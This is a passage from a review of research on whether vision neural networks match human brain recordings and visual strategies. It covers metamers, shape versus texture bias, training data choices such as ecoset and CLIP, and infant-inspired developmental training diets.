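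The types of recording also differ. An electrode picks up a few neurons, while each point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of many, so a model could capture a region's overall response without capturing its individual neurons. The choice of models matters too. DINOv3 had no final training on ImageNet, and comparing versions of one model leaves out most of the differences between the TIMM networks.

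Larger models don't always match human recordings better either. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) reports human ventral stream scores of 0.15 for both the base and large versions of DINOv2, but 0.10 for the giant version, which also has a slightly different design. Three EfficientNets scored between 0.17 and 0.19. No study has yet tested the same models on all these recordings with the same method, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

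### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues point out in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that a network could predict brain activity perfectly without sharing the brain's mechanism, just as a digital clock can predict the time on a mechanical one.

They also describe an experiment in which a network learned to classify pictures by a small patch of pixels whose position gave away the category. The experimenters compared the network with monkey IT by representational similarity analysis, which tests whether two systems treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. The experimenters had placed the patches close together for categories that produced similar activity in IT, and far apart for categories that did not. The network scored about as high as networks trained on ImageNet that had learned the same categories from pictures without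 patches. In unpublished work by the same team, scores from the weighted-sum method also rose sharply when the pictures contained such a patch.

The experimenters chose the positions to produce a match, so this shows only that a shortcut can lead to a high score. But shortcuts could also work with ordinary photographs, because an object's shape and texture normally occur together. A network that detects fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape of a cat. Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers should instead change one property of a picture at a time, as in the tests of shape and texture, and check whether the model responds as people do.

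They also question how far the rankings can be trusted. When they wrote, Brain-Score's results for IT came from only three monkeys and two very similar sets of pictures. One network ranked in the top ten on one test of V1, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245.

A network may not need training to score well. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* that trained networks and networks with random weights sometimes predicted human fMRI recordings about equally well, although they captured different parts of the brain's response. The usual test also predicts in only one direction, from network to brain. The weighted sum can ignore units that don't help predict the brain, so having features that the brain lacks doesn't lower a network's score. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial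 neural networks* (2026) proposes also predicting the network's units from neurons in IT, which could expose such features.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for differences that people notice but networks don't detect. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make metamers for a network, the team started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural photograph. If the photograph showed a dog, the network would also classify the altered noise as a dog.

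People then sorted these pictures into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Metamers from late layers often looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to chance. The first five networks included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a test of how well models predict neural responses. The problem persisted in five other networks that had trained on larger datasets. Training on pictures restyled as paintings, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural photographs.

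Across 26 networks, how recognisable a network's metamers were was not significantly related to its Brain-Score for any of the four areas. A likely reason is that brain recordings use pictures of recognisable objects, while the search for metamers can produce pictures unlike any in the recordings. A network and a brain may respond similarly to the pictures of objects but very differently to these other pictures.

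Web photographs are probably not the main source of this difference. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, even though many were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network. The test is better at ruling models out than at confirming them, because a model that merely copied its input would pass. Its metamers would be identical to the original photographs.

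### Patterns across brain regions

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stricter comparison could separate models with similar scores. They compared 47 models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model, had the highest overall scores, but VGGT, the network trained on several views of a scene, and two versions of CLIP were also among the best. In most brain regions, several models were effectively tied with the leader despite having different architectures, training data and tasks. With the weighted-sum method, the best models predicted a person's brain activity in almost every region at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

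The stricter test uses the relationships between regions. Activity in one person's V1, for example, closely resembles activity in another person's V1 and resembles activity in other regions to varying degrees. This pattern of resemblance is characteristic of V1 and very consistent from person to person, so a model layer that resembles V1 should produce the same pattern when researchers compare it with all the regions. A layer that matches V1 and much later areas equally well doesn't behave like V1, though it may still be useful for prediction.

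No model's patterns matched the human ones as closely as people's patterns matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models did poorly in most regions despite their high ordinary scores, and requiring both a high score and the right pattern left far fewer candidates. The test compares patterns of similarity, so passing it would not prove that a model uses the brain's mechanism. Höfling and colleagues therefore distinguish tools that predict brain activity from models that explain how the brain produces it. Larger networks may keep improving as tools even if their strategies move further from the brain's.

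## Does the choice of images change what a network relies on?

The choice of training images can greatly change a network's strategy. If researchers repaint the objects in ImageNet, or only crop and recolour the photographs differently during training, a network that would otherwise rely on texture can learn to rely mostly on shape, even with the same architecture and labels. The evidence about large web collections is weaker because a new collection usually comes with a new training task.

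### Painting over the textures

In one of the best-controlled experiments, training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to replace the texture of each ImageNet photograph with the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. The outlines mostly remained, but texture was no longer a good guide to the label because the painting had nothing to do with the category. In the cow-and-camel calculation, this is like making the backgrounds random while leaving the animals' shapes alone.

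The BagNets can use only small patches of a picture, so their results confirm that the change removed most of the useful texture. The table shows how often the right category was among a network's top five predictions.

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on repainted pictures | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted pictures | Trained on repainted pictures, tested on photographs |
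|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 16.4% | 82.6% |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 4.2% | 53.0% |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 10.9% |

ResNet-50 did poorly on the repainted photographs when it was trained on ordinary ones, but it worked well on ordinary photographs after training on the repainted ones.

The photographs, labels and architecture stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of image content well. However, the cue-conflict test also uses style transfer, which might favour a network trained on such pictures. To reduce this risk, the team used a different method for the training set. The network's strategy didn't become human in every respect. It coped better than the standard network with almost every kind of distortion but worse with blur, perhaps because paintings add a lot of fine detail.

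The accuracy of the network's first guess on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets together gave 74.6%, and a final round on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network. This last network was also better at locating objects. Its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it still relied on shape after that final round.

### Cropping, blur and colour

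People don't learn to see from repainted images of cats, so it matters whether more ordinary changes have the same effect. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied data augmentation, in which the training program alters each photograph at random before the network receives it. This changes the images the network trains on without adding any photographs.

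The usual alteration is a random crop that covers 8% to 100% of the picture. A small crop from a picture of a dog may contain only fur, but its label is still "dog". Cropping should therefore make shape less reliable than texture. When the researchers always used the centre of the picture instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, and also rose in the three other networks they tried.

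Distorting the colours, blurring the pictures or adding noise also reduced texture bias. The researchers applied each change to a random half of the training examples. The effects added up, as the table shows for ResNet-50. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training on ImageNet | Shape bias | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
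| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to 75% of examples | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

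The share of answers matching the shape more than tripled, so the network became better at using shape, not just worse at using texture. Its accuracy on sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The altered images account for a shape bias of 55% rather than 62%, because the last step in the table changed the length of training and not the images.

Architecture and training task had smaller effects. A network that used attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of its convolutional counterpart. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. Self-supervised versions of ResNet-50, which learn without labels, ranged from 14.4% to 37.0%. SimCLR scored highest, but it also trains on pictures with distorted colours and blur. When Hermann and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised network on pictures altered in the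 same way, its shape bias was 40.4%, so the altered images are a better explanation for SimCLR's score than the training task.

The networks had no special difficulty in learning shape. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name a large letter made up of small copies of another letter at least as accurately as the small letters. Networks trained on ImageNet also contained plenty of shape information that they didn't use. A simple readout from AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, but some of the shape information was then lost in the layers that produce the answer. Training on different images might therefore work partly by changing which of the available features a network uses.

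### Categories that matter to people

ImageNet's contest set has many categories for dogs but none for people. In 2021, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, introduced ecoset, whose 565 categories better reflect what people see and talk about. They gave each English noun a score:

score = 0.5 × (word frequency / highest word frequency) + 0.5 × (concreteness / highest concreteness)

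The word frequencies come from film and television subtitles, and the concreteness ratings from people, who rate "strawberry" as far more concrete than "hope". The researchers took the 3,500 nouns with the highest scores, kept names at the everyday level, such as "dog" but not "terrier" or "animal", and left out parts of objects. The final list includes "man", "woman" and "child".

About 94% of ecoset's images come from the full ImageNet collection, but only 12.7% are also in the contest set. The two sets therefore have almost the same source of images and differ in their selection of subjects and labels.

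The researchers trained ten copies of each of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the purpose-built vNet, on each dataset. They then compared the networks with higher visual areas of the human brain using representational similarity analysis. They fitted no weights, so a network's less brain-like features also counted in the comparison. The table shows the largest gains from ecoset in the networks' final layers, in percentage points of the variance that a model could explain.

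| Comparison | AlexNet | vNet |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, five people viewing 1,200 natural photographs | 13 | 17 |
| fMRI, 15 people viewing 92 objects on grey | 12 | 9 |
| People arranging the same 92 objects by similarity | 6.8 | 5.7 |

Mehrer and colleagues call the gains modest, but the gains are consistent. To rule out differences in the number of categories or images as the cause, the team cut both datasets to 565 categories of matching sizes and retrained vNet. Ecoset still gave the better match.

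This control is strong, but it doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. Dogs are labelled "dog" in ecoset but by breed in ImageNet, and texture is more useful for identifying breeds. The gains were largest for people and animals, although living things make up only 19% of ecoset, compared with 39% of the ImageNet contest set. The researchers suggest that the better choice of categories or the everyday level of the labels could be responsible. The experiment also measures how well the networks match human brains and judgements, so it doesn't show which features they use.

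### Everyday scenes, satellites and cells

Self-supervised training removes the problem of labels. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a DINOv3 model with 300 million weights, each from scratch on 10 million images. The first copy was trained on everyday pictures from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, the second on satellite images, and the third on fluorescent microscope images of cells. The architecture and the length of training were the same. Each run processed about 10 billion examples, so each picture appeared about a thousand times on average.

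The researchers compared the copies with human brain recordings using three scores. The encoding score is a standard prediction score. The spatial score measures whether later layers best match regions further from V1, and the temporal score measures whether they best match later responses. The copy trained on everyday pictures scored highest on all three, with statistically significant differences (p < 0.001). Its advantage extended from V1 to a region of the prefrontal cortex.

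Training on satellite and cell images also raised all three scores compared with an untrained network. According to Raugel and colleagues, all these kinds of image share some simple statistics that are enough to produce a partial match with early visual areas.

Few experiments isolate the effect of the training images so well, but the contrast between the image sets is extreme. People had viewed everyday scenes in the scanner, so the test pictures were also much more like the training images of the copy trained on everyday pictures. The result doesn't show which everyday photographs are best for training.

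*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared networks using two convolutional architectures and four training sets: ImageNet, CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, the 1.8 million images of Places365, and 3.5 billion Instagram images. For both architectures, networks trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of neurons significantly better than the alternatives did. A training set thousands of times larger can therefore produce a worse match to neurons. However, CLIP learns from captions and the other networks don't, so differences in the training task may explain part of the result.

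ImageNet might have an advantage because it shows objects close up and centred. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* raises the possibility that such views are critical for learning about objects, and that adding faces and scenes to the training images could make a network worse at predicting brain responses to objects. If so, photographers' habit of centring the subject might help a network match the brain's responses to pictures of single objects.

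### Which picture is the odd one out?

Human alignment can also mean that a model and people agree about which things are alike. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues measured this with an odd-one-out task in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). The data came from 5,301 online workers, who had seen three pictures at a time, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and chosen the one least like the others. They gave 1.46 million answers about 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and because people often disagree, no model could score above about 67%.

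To get a network's answer, the researchers took the list of numbers it produced for each picture and calculated the similarity of each pair:

similarity of pictures 1 and 2 = (*x*₁ · *x*₂) / (|*x*₁| × |*x*₂|)

The numerator is large when the two lists have high numbers in the same places, and the division removes the effect of how large the numbers are overall. The odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. If the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra, the network's answer is the candelabra.

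A network's ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to its agreement with people (correlation 0.10). Changing the architecture while keeping the training task fixed had little effect on agreement, as did adding weights. Changing the error measure for the same ResNet-50 had a large effect. Among the self-supervised networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people more than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, despite having lower ImageNet accuracy. All five learn to match crops of the same picture, but only SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also learn to separate different pictures.

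The training set also mattered, most clearly after the researchers used some of the human answers to fit a simple adjustment to each network's features. With this adjustment, models trained on image-text pairs and a large vision transformer trained on Google's private JFT-3B collection scored between 60% and 61.5%, higher than the networks trained on ImageNet. Before the adjustment, the ranking depended more on the subject, and the image-text models were among the worst for vehicles.

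The image-text models learned from 400 million to 6.6 billion pairs but reached similar scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that even larger collections would close the gap. A model built only from people's answers reached 64%, so the image-text models had room to improve.

These comparisons isolate the effects of training task and architecture better than the effect of the images, because the models with the most data were ready-made and differed in other ways. Still, the JFT model learned from category labels and did about as well as the models that learned from captions, so captions can't be necessary for this level of agreement. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, in which training data and task often mattered more than architecture for how well models matched brains and behaviour.

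One result conflicts with the case for ecoset. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that three networks trained on ecoset agreed less with human similarity judgements than networks trained on ImageNet did. Differences between the test pictures may explain part of the conflict. Of the 92 objects in the behavioural test by Mehrer and colleagues, 48 were faces or bodies of people and animals, which is where ecoset helped most. The odd-one-out pictures cover a far wider range of objects. But ecoset also improved the match with fMRI for 1,200 natural photographs, only eight of which showed people, so the difference in pictures can't be the whole explanation. Whether ecoset makes a network more human-like seems to depend on the test.

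### Why does CLIP cope with unusual pictures?

CLIP is more accurate than ImageNet classifiers on sketches, artworks and objects seen from odd angles. Although this is a difference in accuracy, its cause is also relevant to visual strategy, because a network that relied heavily on the usual textures or backgrounds of ImageNet objects should do badly on such pictures.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, their content, the captions, the wording of the category names at test time, and the error measure that compares images with captions. They needed a score that wouldn't rise just because a model was better at everything, so they used effective robustness:

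effective robustness = accuracy on the unusual pictures − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in much the same way as ImageNet's own, most of these classifiers lose about 12 points, while CLIP loses about 6. A classifier that scores 75% on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet score that gets 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of six points.

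Earlier research had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against the number of images as the cause of differences in robustness. To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained networks either to match the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, or to name the photographs' categories. The networks trained on captions fell on roughly the same curve as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so learning from captions brought no clear gain in robustness.

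The team also ran the reverse experiment on 15 million captioned photographs. They first trained a network on the images alone, then turned the captions into labels by searching them for category names. Without a language model, this method reached about the same accuracy as CLIP training. They concluded that the variety of the images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

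Using the same photographs with labels and with captions is a strong design, but the scale was small, and the best of these caption-trained models reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. The text for 94% of the photographs contained the category name, which made it closer to a label than many web captions are. The test could therefore have missed an effect of language that appears only with hundreds of millions of ordinary captions.

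### Near-copies of the test pictures

The apparent benefit of variety could also come from having test images, or close copies of them, in the training data. LAION contains many sketches and artworks, and some are almost identical to pictures in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier LAION collection of 400 million pairs contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a common test set. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those least similar to anything in it.

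This correlation doesn't prove that the similar pictures are responsible, since a sketch with many near-copies on the web may just be typical and easy. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the similar pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that, so LAION was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was.

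Accuracy dropped on some test sets but remained high overall, so near-copies can't be the main reason for CLIP's performance. This is good evidence about the data, because the researchers used the same kind of model and training each time and changed only the images. But the deletions could have left sketches of other subjects, and CLIP might have learned from them how sketches work in general. The researchers also measured similarity with a CLIP model, which could overlook differences that people would notice.

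In a separate experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the images least like those in six common test sets. The remaining 100 million, a quarter of the collection, were enough to match CLIP's original accuracy, so most of the deleted images had added little for these tests. The subset might do less well on other tests, though, because it was chosen for its similarity to these six. Filtering images to preserve accuracy also does not necessarily remove shortcuts.

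### Do captions move a model towards shape?

Robustness and shape bias are different measurements, so captions might still affect the cues a model uses. At test time, the wording of the category names affects CLIP's shape bias, but isolating the effect of language during training requires comparing networks trained on the same images.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, kept the images fixed and added information from a language model. In the explicit version of their method, the language model turns a description of each category into a list of numbers. The image network then has to name the pictures and also reproduce the similarities between the descriptions:

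total error = naming error + λ × mean squared difference between image similarities and text similarities

If the descriptions of a cat and a dog are similar, the network's lists for pictures of cats and dogs should be similar too. The number λ sets how much weight this requirement gets. In the implicit version, the image features pass through a fixed part of a language model before the network names the picture.

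Both versions made the network rely more on shape when tested on cue-conflict images made from small ImageNet pictures. They also reduced its reliance on shortcuts. In one test, the network had to tell women from men after training on faces that were mostly blonde women and men with other hair colours. Another test used Waterbirds. The table shows accuracy on the groups that break the pattern.

| Test group | Labels only | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
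|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Land birds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Water birds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The explicit version is better evidence that language can change a network's strategy, because it doesn't change the architecture. The implicit version adds layers and adjusts the weights differently, so part of its advantage may not come from language. Both versions differ from training on captions, because their descriptions apply to a whole category and come from a model that has already learned how words relate, while a caption describes one picture, often badly. The networks and datasets were also small.

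The guided networks still misclassified most water birds on land. The gain was even smaller on a set of tiny photographs in which each of the ten categories had its own colour tint. Accuracy there rose from 16.5% to about 18%, compared with 10% for guessing. The tint marks the category so reliably that a description of a frog or a truck does little to stop the network from relying on it. Adding training pictures with other tints would reduce that reliance.

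## Would a child's visual experience teach a more human strategy?

Networks rely much more on shape when their training imitates how a child's eyesight develops, even if the images are still web photographs. But so far, models trained only on video from infants' head cameras recognise objects less well than models trained on web images, and they barely connect words with pictures.

### The proposal

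*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) responds to Bowers and colleagues, who blame the architecture of networks for their failure to learn human strategies. Linsley and Serre put more of the blame on the training images and task, mainly because networks with ordinary architectures became more human-like after training with ClickMe maps. This shows that the architectures can support a more human strategy. But the maps show a network where people find the evidence, and no infant gets such instruction, so a child's ordinary experience might not have the same effect.

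Earlier attempts to train networks on first-person video had brought little benefit, possibly because the datasets were too small. Linsley and Serre therefore suggest using software that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. It could generate unlimited moving views, as seen by two eyes, and combine them with touch and language. They also expect researchers to need new training tasks, such as predicting what comes next. Linsley and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2025, arguing that researchers now have enough computing power to try it on a much larger scale. Neither article tests the proposal. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017) had already called for closer links between machine learning and research on human cognition.

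Children are a promising model partly because they learn to see well quickly. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023) tested how well 146 children and nine adults identified objects in distorted pictures. By age five, children coped with the distortions nearly as well as adults, relative to their accuracy on clear pictures. This ability therefore can't depend on decades of visual experience.

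A child's visual experience differs from a web collection in what the child looks at and in how well the child's eyes work. Researchers can imitate immature eyesight by altering ordinary photographs, but they need video to imitate what a child looks at.

### Children treated late for cataracts

Newborns see a blurred world with weak contrast and little colour, and their vision improves rapidly over the first year. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) describes the "adaptive initial degradation" hypothesis, which holds that poor early vision is useful. An infant who can't see fine detail has to learn from larger patterns, and may keep relying on them after the detail becomes visible.

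Some of the evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. After surgery, these children begin to see with more mature eyes than a newborn's, so they miss the blurriest period. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, cite findings that such children could tell faces apart by local features but not by how the features were arranged, and that they recognised grey pictures much less well than coloured ones.

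Both findings fit the hypothesis, but besides missing a period of blurry vision, these children spent months seeing almost nothing. According to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*, each additional week without clear sight in the first three or four months of life causes a lasting loss of acuity. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* reports permanent problems perceiving the arrangement of facial features, even in people treated as early as four months after birth. Infants still see poorly at that age, so these patients had some of the blurry period ahead of them. Their problems may come from the lost visual experience rather than from starting with vision that was too sharp.

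### Starting with blurred, grey pictures

Researchers can't ethically control what infants see, so they test the effects of early visual experience by controlling the pictures used to train neural networks. Vogelsang and colleagues review several such experiments. Networks trained on blurred faces before sharp ones learned coarser filters and performed best on faces at different levels of blur. Training on pictures with various amounts of blur, including strong blur, raised a network's shape bias and made its activity more similar to recordings from monkeys. Another experiment, which either mixed blurred and sharp pictures or switched from one to the other, produced a smaller rise in shape bias. Networks trained first on grey pictures performed better when colours later changed or disappeared.

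These experiments changed either blur or colour, but infants' sharpness of sight and colour vision improve together. Vogelsang and colleagues therefore trained an adapted AlexNet on blurred, grey ImageNet pictures for 100 passes through the training set, then on sharp, coloured ones for another 100. They trained a second network on sharp, coloured pictures throughout. The first network had a much stronger shape bias in all five repetitions.

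It also kept many first-layer filters that responded to coarse patterns and ignored colour, even after 100 passes with sharp, coloured pictures. When the researchers switched off the least colour-sensitive filters, less than a quarter of the total, the shape bias disappeared. Switching off the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. The early pictures therefore seem to have left the network with filters that it continued to use for shape. But comparing these two networks can't show whether the blurred pictures have to come first or just have to be included.

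### Eyesight from birth to age 25

Lu and colleagues designed a more detailed schedule, the developmental visual diet. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity. The network's simulated age rises with each pass through the training set, and the training program alters every photograph to match eyesight at that age. The underlying photographs and their labels stay the same.

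The program first blurs the picture according to acuity:

blur width = 4 × (20/600) × *w* / (100 × *x*)

Here *w* is the width of the picture in pixels and *x* is the acuity as a fraction. An acuity of 20/600 means that a person must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, this acuity gives a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 pixels at the normal adult acuity of 20/20.

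The contrast step treats the picture as a sum of striped patterns with different widths, directions and strengths. It deletes every pattern whose strength is below a threshold:

threshold = *β* × *P* × (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/*λ*, 1)

*P* is the strength of the strongest pattern in the picture, *C* is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and *t* is the age in months. The constant *β* sets the threshold at birth, and *λ* affects how quickly the threshold falls. If *β* is 0.0001, *C* is 0.5 and the simulated age is below *λ*, the program deletes every pattern with less than 1/20,000 of the strongest pattern's strength. This removes more than it may seem to, because a few coarse patterns account for most of the strength in a typical photograph.

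Blur weakens all fine patterns, including those that form sharp outlines. The contrast threshold removes only weak patterns, whatever their width. Lu and colleagues argue that strong coarse patterns carry most of an object's overall form, while weak ones add little more than uniform texture.

Finally, the program mixes a grey version of the picture with the coloured one:

altered picture = (1 − *S*) × grey picture + *S* × coloured picture

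The colour sensitivity *S* rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. Training lasts 300 passes. The three main versions of the diet advance the simulated age by one, two or four months per pass, so they reach age 25 after 300, 150 and 75 passes respectively.

### Effects on shape bias

Lu and colleagues tested the diet mainly on ResNet-50 networks trained on ecoset, the collection built around everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. One version of the diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.03%. Another raised the shape bias to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy. These shape biases are medians over the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test, so they aren't exactly comparable with scores that pool all the answers.

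The comparison isolates the effect of the diet well, because both kinds of network had the same photographs, labels, architecture, length of training and random alterations. The alterations left out the very small crops that encourage a network to rely on texture. Both scores improved, whereas repainting ImageNet, or distorting its colours and adding noise, had raised shape bias but lowered accuracy somewhat.

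When the researchers presented the same stages of eyesight in random rather than chronological order, the network had a lower shape bias, meaning that fewer of its answers matched the shape and more matched the texture. With the chronological order, a strong shape bias had appeared by a simulated age of 20 months, and it lasted as the pictures became sharper.

To separate the effects of the three abilities, Lu and colleagues trained networks in which only some of the abilities developed. Contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while acuity development alone gave 0.41, not far above ordinary training. Earlier experiments with blur may therefore have missed the more important limitation of infant vision. However, the researchers trained only one network for each condition, and their contrast alteration follows human measurements less closely than their blur does. The blur comes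 directly from measured acuity, but they chose *β* and *λ* by trying different values on a smaller version of ecoset and comparing accuracy and shape bias. A weaker contrast threshold might have had less effect.

### Did the networks get better at using shape?

Wolff and colleagues raised a model's shape bias just by blurring the test pictures. The networks trained on the developmental diet saw the test pictures at full resolution, so these results must come from a change in what the networks had learned, not from blur at test time.

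A higher shape bias can also come from weaker use of texture, so IllusionBench, which uses hidden shapes, is a useful separate check. Networks trained on repainted photographs had a high shape bias but did poorly on the hidden shapes. The best network trained on the diet named 36.21% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, which is good evidence that it had become better at recognising overall form. It still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, which people see easily.

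Networks trained on the diet were also about twice as accurate as ordinary ones on pictures with the most severe noise, blur and weather effects. Under one kind of adversarial attack, the ordinary network was 11% accurate and the network trained on the diet was 39% accurate. These attacks were weak, though. They changed the picture by at most 0.001, while one of the adversarially trained comparison networks had been trained against changes of about 0.016 on the same scale. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks similar to those in their training, but the diet protected better against random noise and took less than a quarter of the computation.

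The rise in shape bias also appeared with ImageNet, in other convolutional networks and vision transformers, and in two kinds of self-supervised training. The largest dataset in these experiments, Ecoset, had 1.5 million images, less than a thousandth as many as DINOv3's. A network trained on billions of images might learn to use shape without the diet, or it might train long enough after the early stages to return to relying on texture. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

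The diet doesn't change what the photographs show, so the cows still stand on grass. Poor eyesight can hide the texture of the grass, but once colour appears, a green area behind an animal could still be a useful shortcut. Lu and colleagues suggest combining their diet with video from a child's point of view.

### Adding movement

Cai and colleagues tried a combination of this kind with self-supervised networks. Their training method, CATDiet, moves from grey to coloured pictures and from blurred to sharp, with five stages for each change. It also trains the network to give similar outputs for neighbouring video frames, which usually show the same object from slightly different angles. The first set of videos circled single objects from ten categories, and the researchers took ten frames from each video, about 36 degrees apart.

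The table shows results for a ResNet trained with SimCLR. The error score for damaged pictures is an average over 15 kinds of damage, and lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Error score on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grey to coloured only | 68.5% | 84.8% |
| Blurred to sharp only | 55.8% | 86.9% |
| Matching neighbouring frames only | 60.9% | 86.2% |
| All three (CATDiet) | 72.9% | 72.0% |

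The order mattered here too. For the colour schedule, the error score was 84.8% in the natural order, 87.3% with the stages shuffled and 94.1% with them reversed. Training only on fully coloured pictures gave 90.8%.

Cai and colleagues also compare their network with infants on a visual cliff, a glass floor over an apparent drop that babies hesitate to cross once they can perceive depth. The network correctly judged the depth in three computer-generated scenes, while a network trained on the shuffled stages failed. This is weak evidence because each scene required only a yes-or-no answer and all three faced the deep side.

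CombDiet uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training, then switches to ordinary self-supervised training while still matching neighbouring frames. Cai and colleagues trained four networks this way on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn by one infant. All four recognised objects in the infant's videos and judged depth better than with standard training. On ImageNet pictures, two were slightly better and two slightly worse.

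The evidence about shape is mixed. On cue-conflict images, the score for shape rose from 19.8% to 29.1% in the network that gained most, but only from 19.1% to 19.2% in the one that gained least. Unlike the usual shape bias, this score divides each network's shape answers by the number of pictures that any of the three networks under comparison classified by either shape or texture. A network therefore can't raise its score just by giving fewer texture answers. Accuracy on silhouettes rose from 51.1% to 62.2% in one network, stayed at 46.7% in another and fell from 54.4% to 41.1% in a third. Both tests used only three categories of object. These results don't support the researchers' claim that the shape bias becomes even more pronounced on silhouettes. *Learning from infant perspective* reports that children do much better, identifying silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures.

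CombDiet changes eyesight and the use of movement together, so its advantage over standard training could come from either. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) provides more direct evidence about movement. The researchers trained transformers on the views of an agent moving through its surroundings, and the models changed from relying on colour to relying on shape. By varying this experience, they found that seeing many views of the same object caused the change. This supports the idea that moving around an object helps an observer learn its shape.

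### Learning from infants' cameras

Two large collections of infant video are available for training. SAYCam contains about 400 hours from three children, and BabyView contains 863 hours from 31 children. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, 863 hours is only about ten weeks of waking life. The content also differs from that of a web collection. In an earlier camera project, infants' views shifted from faces to hands over the first two years.

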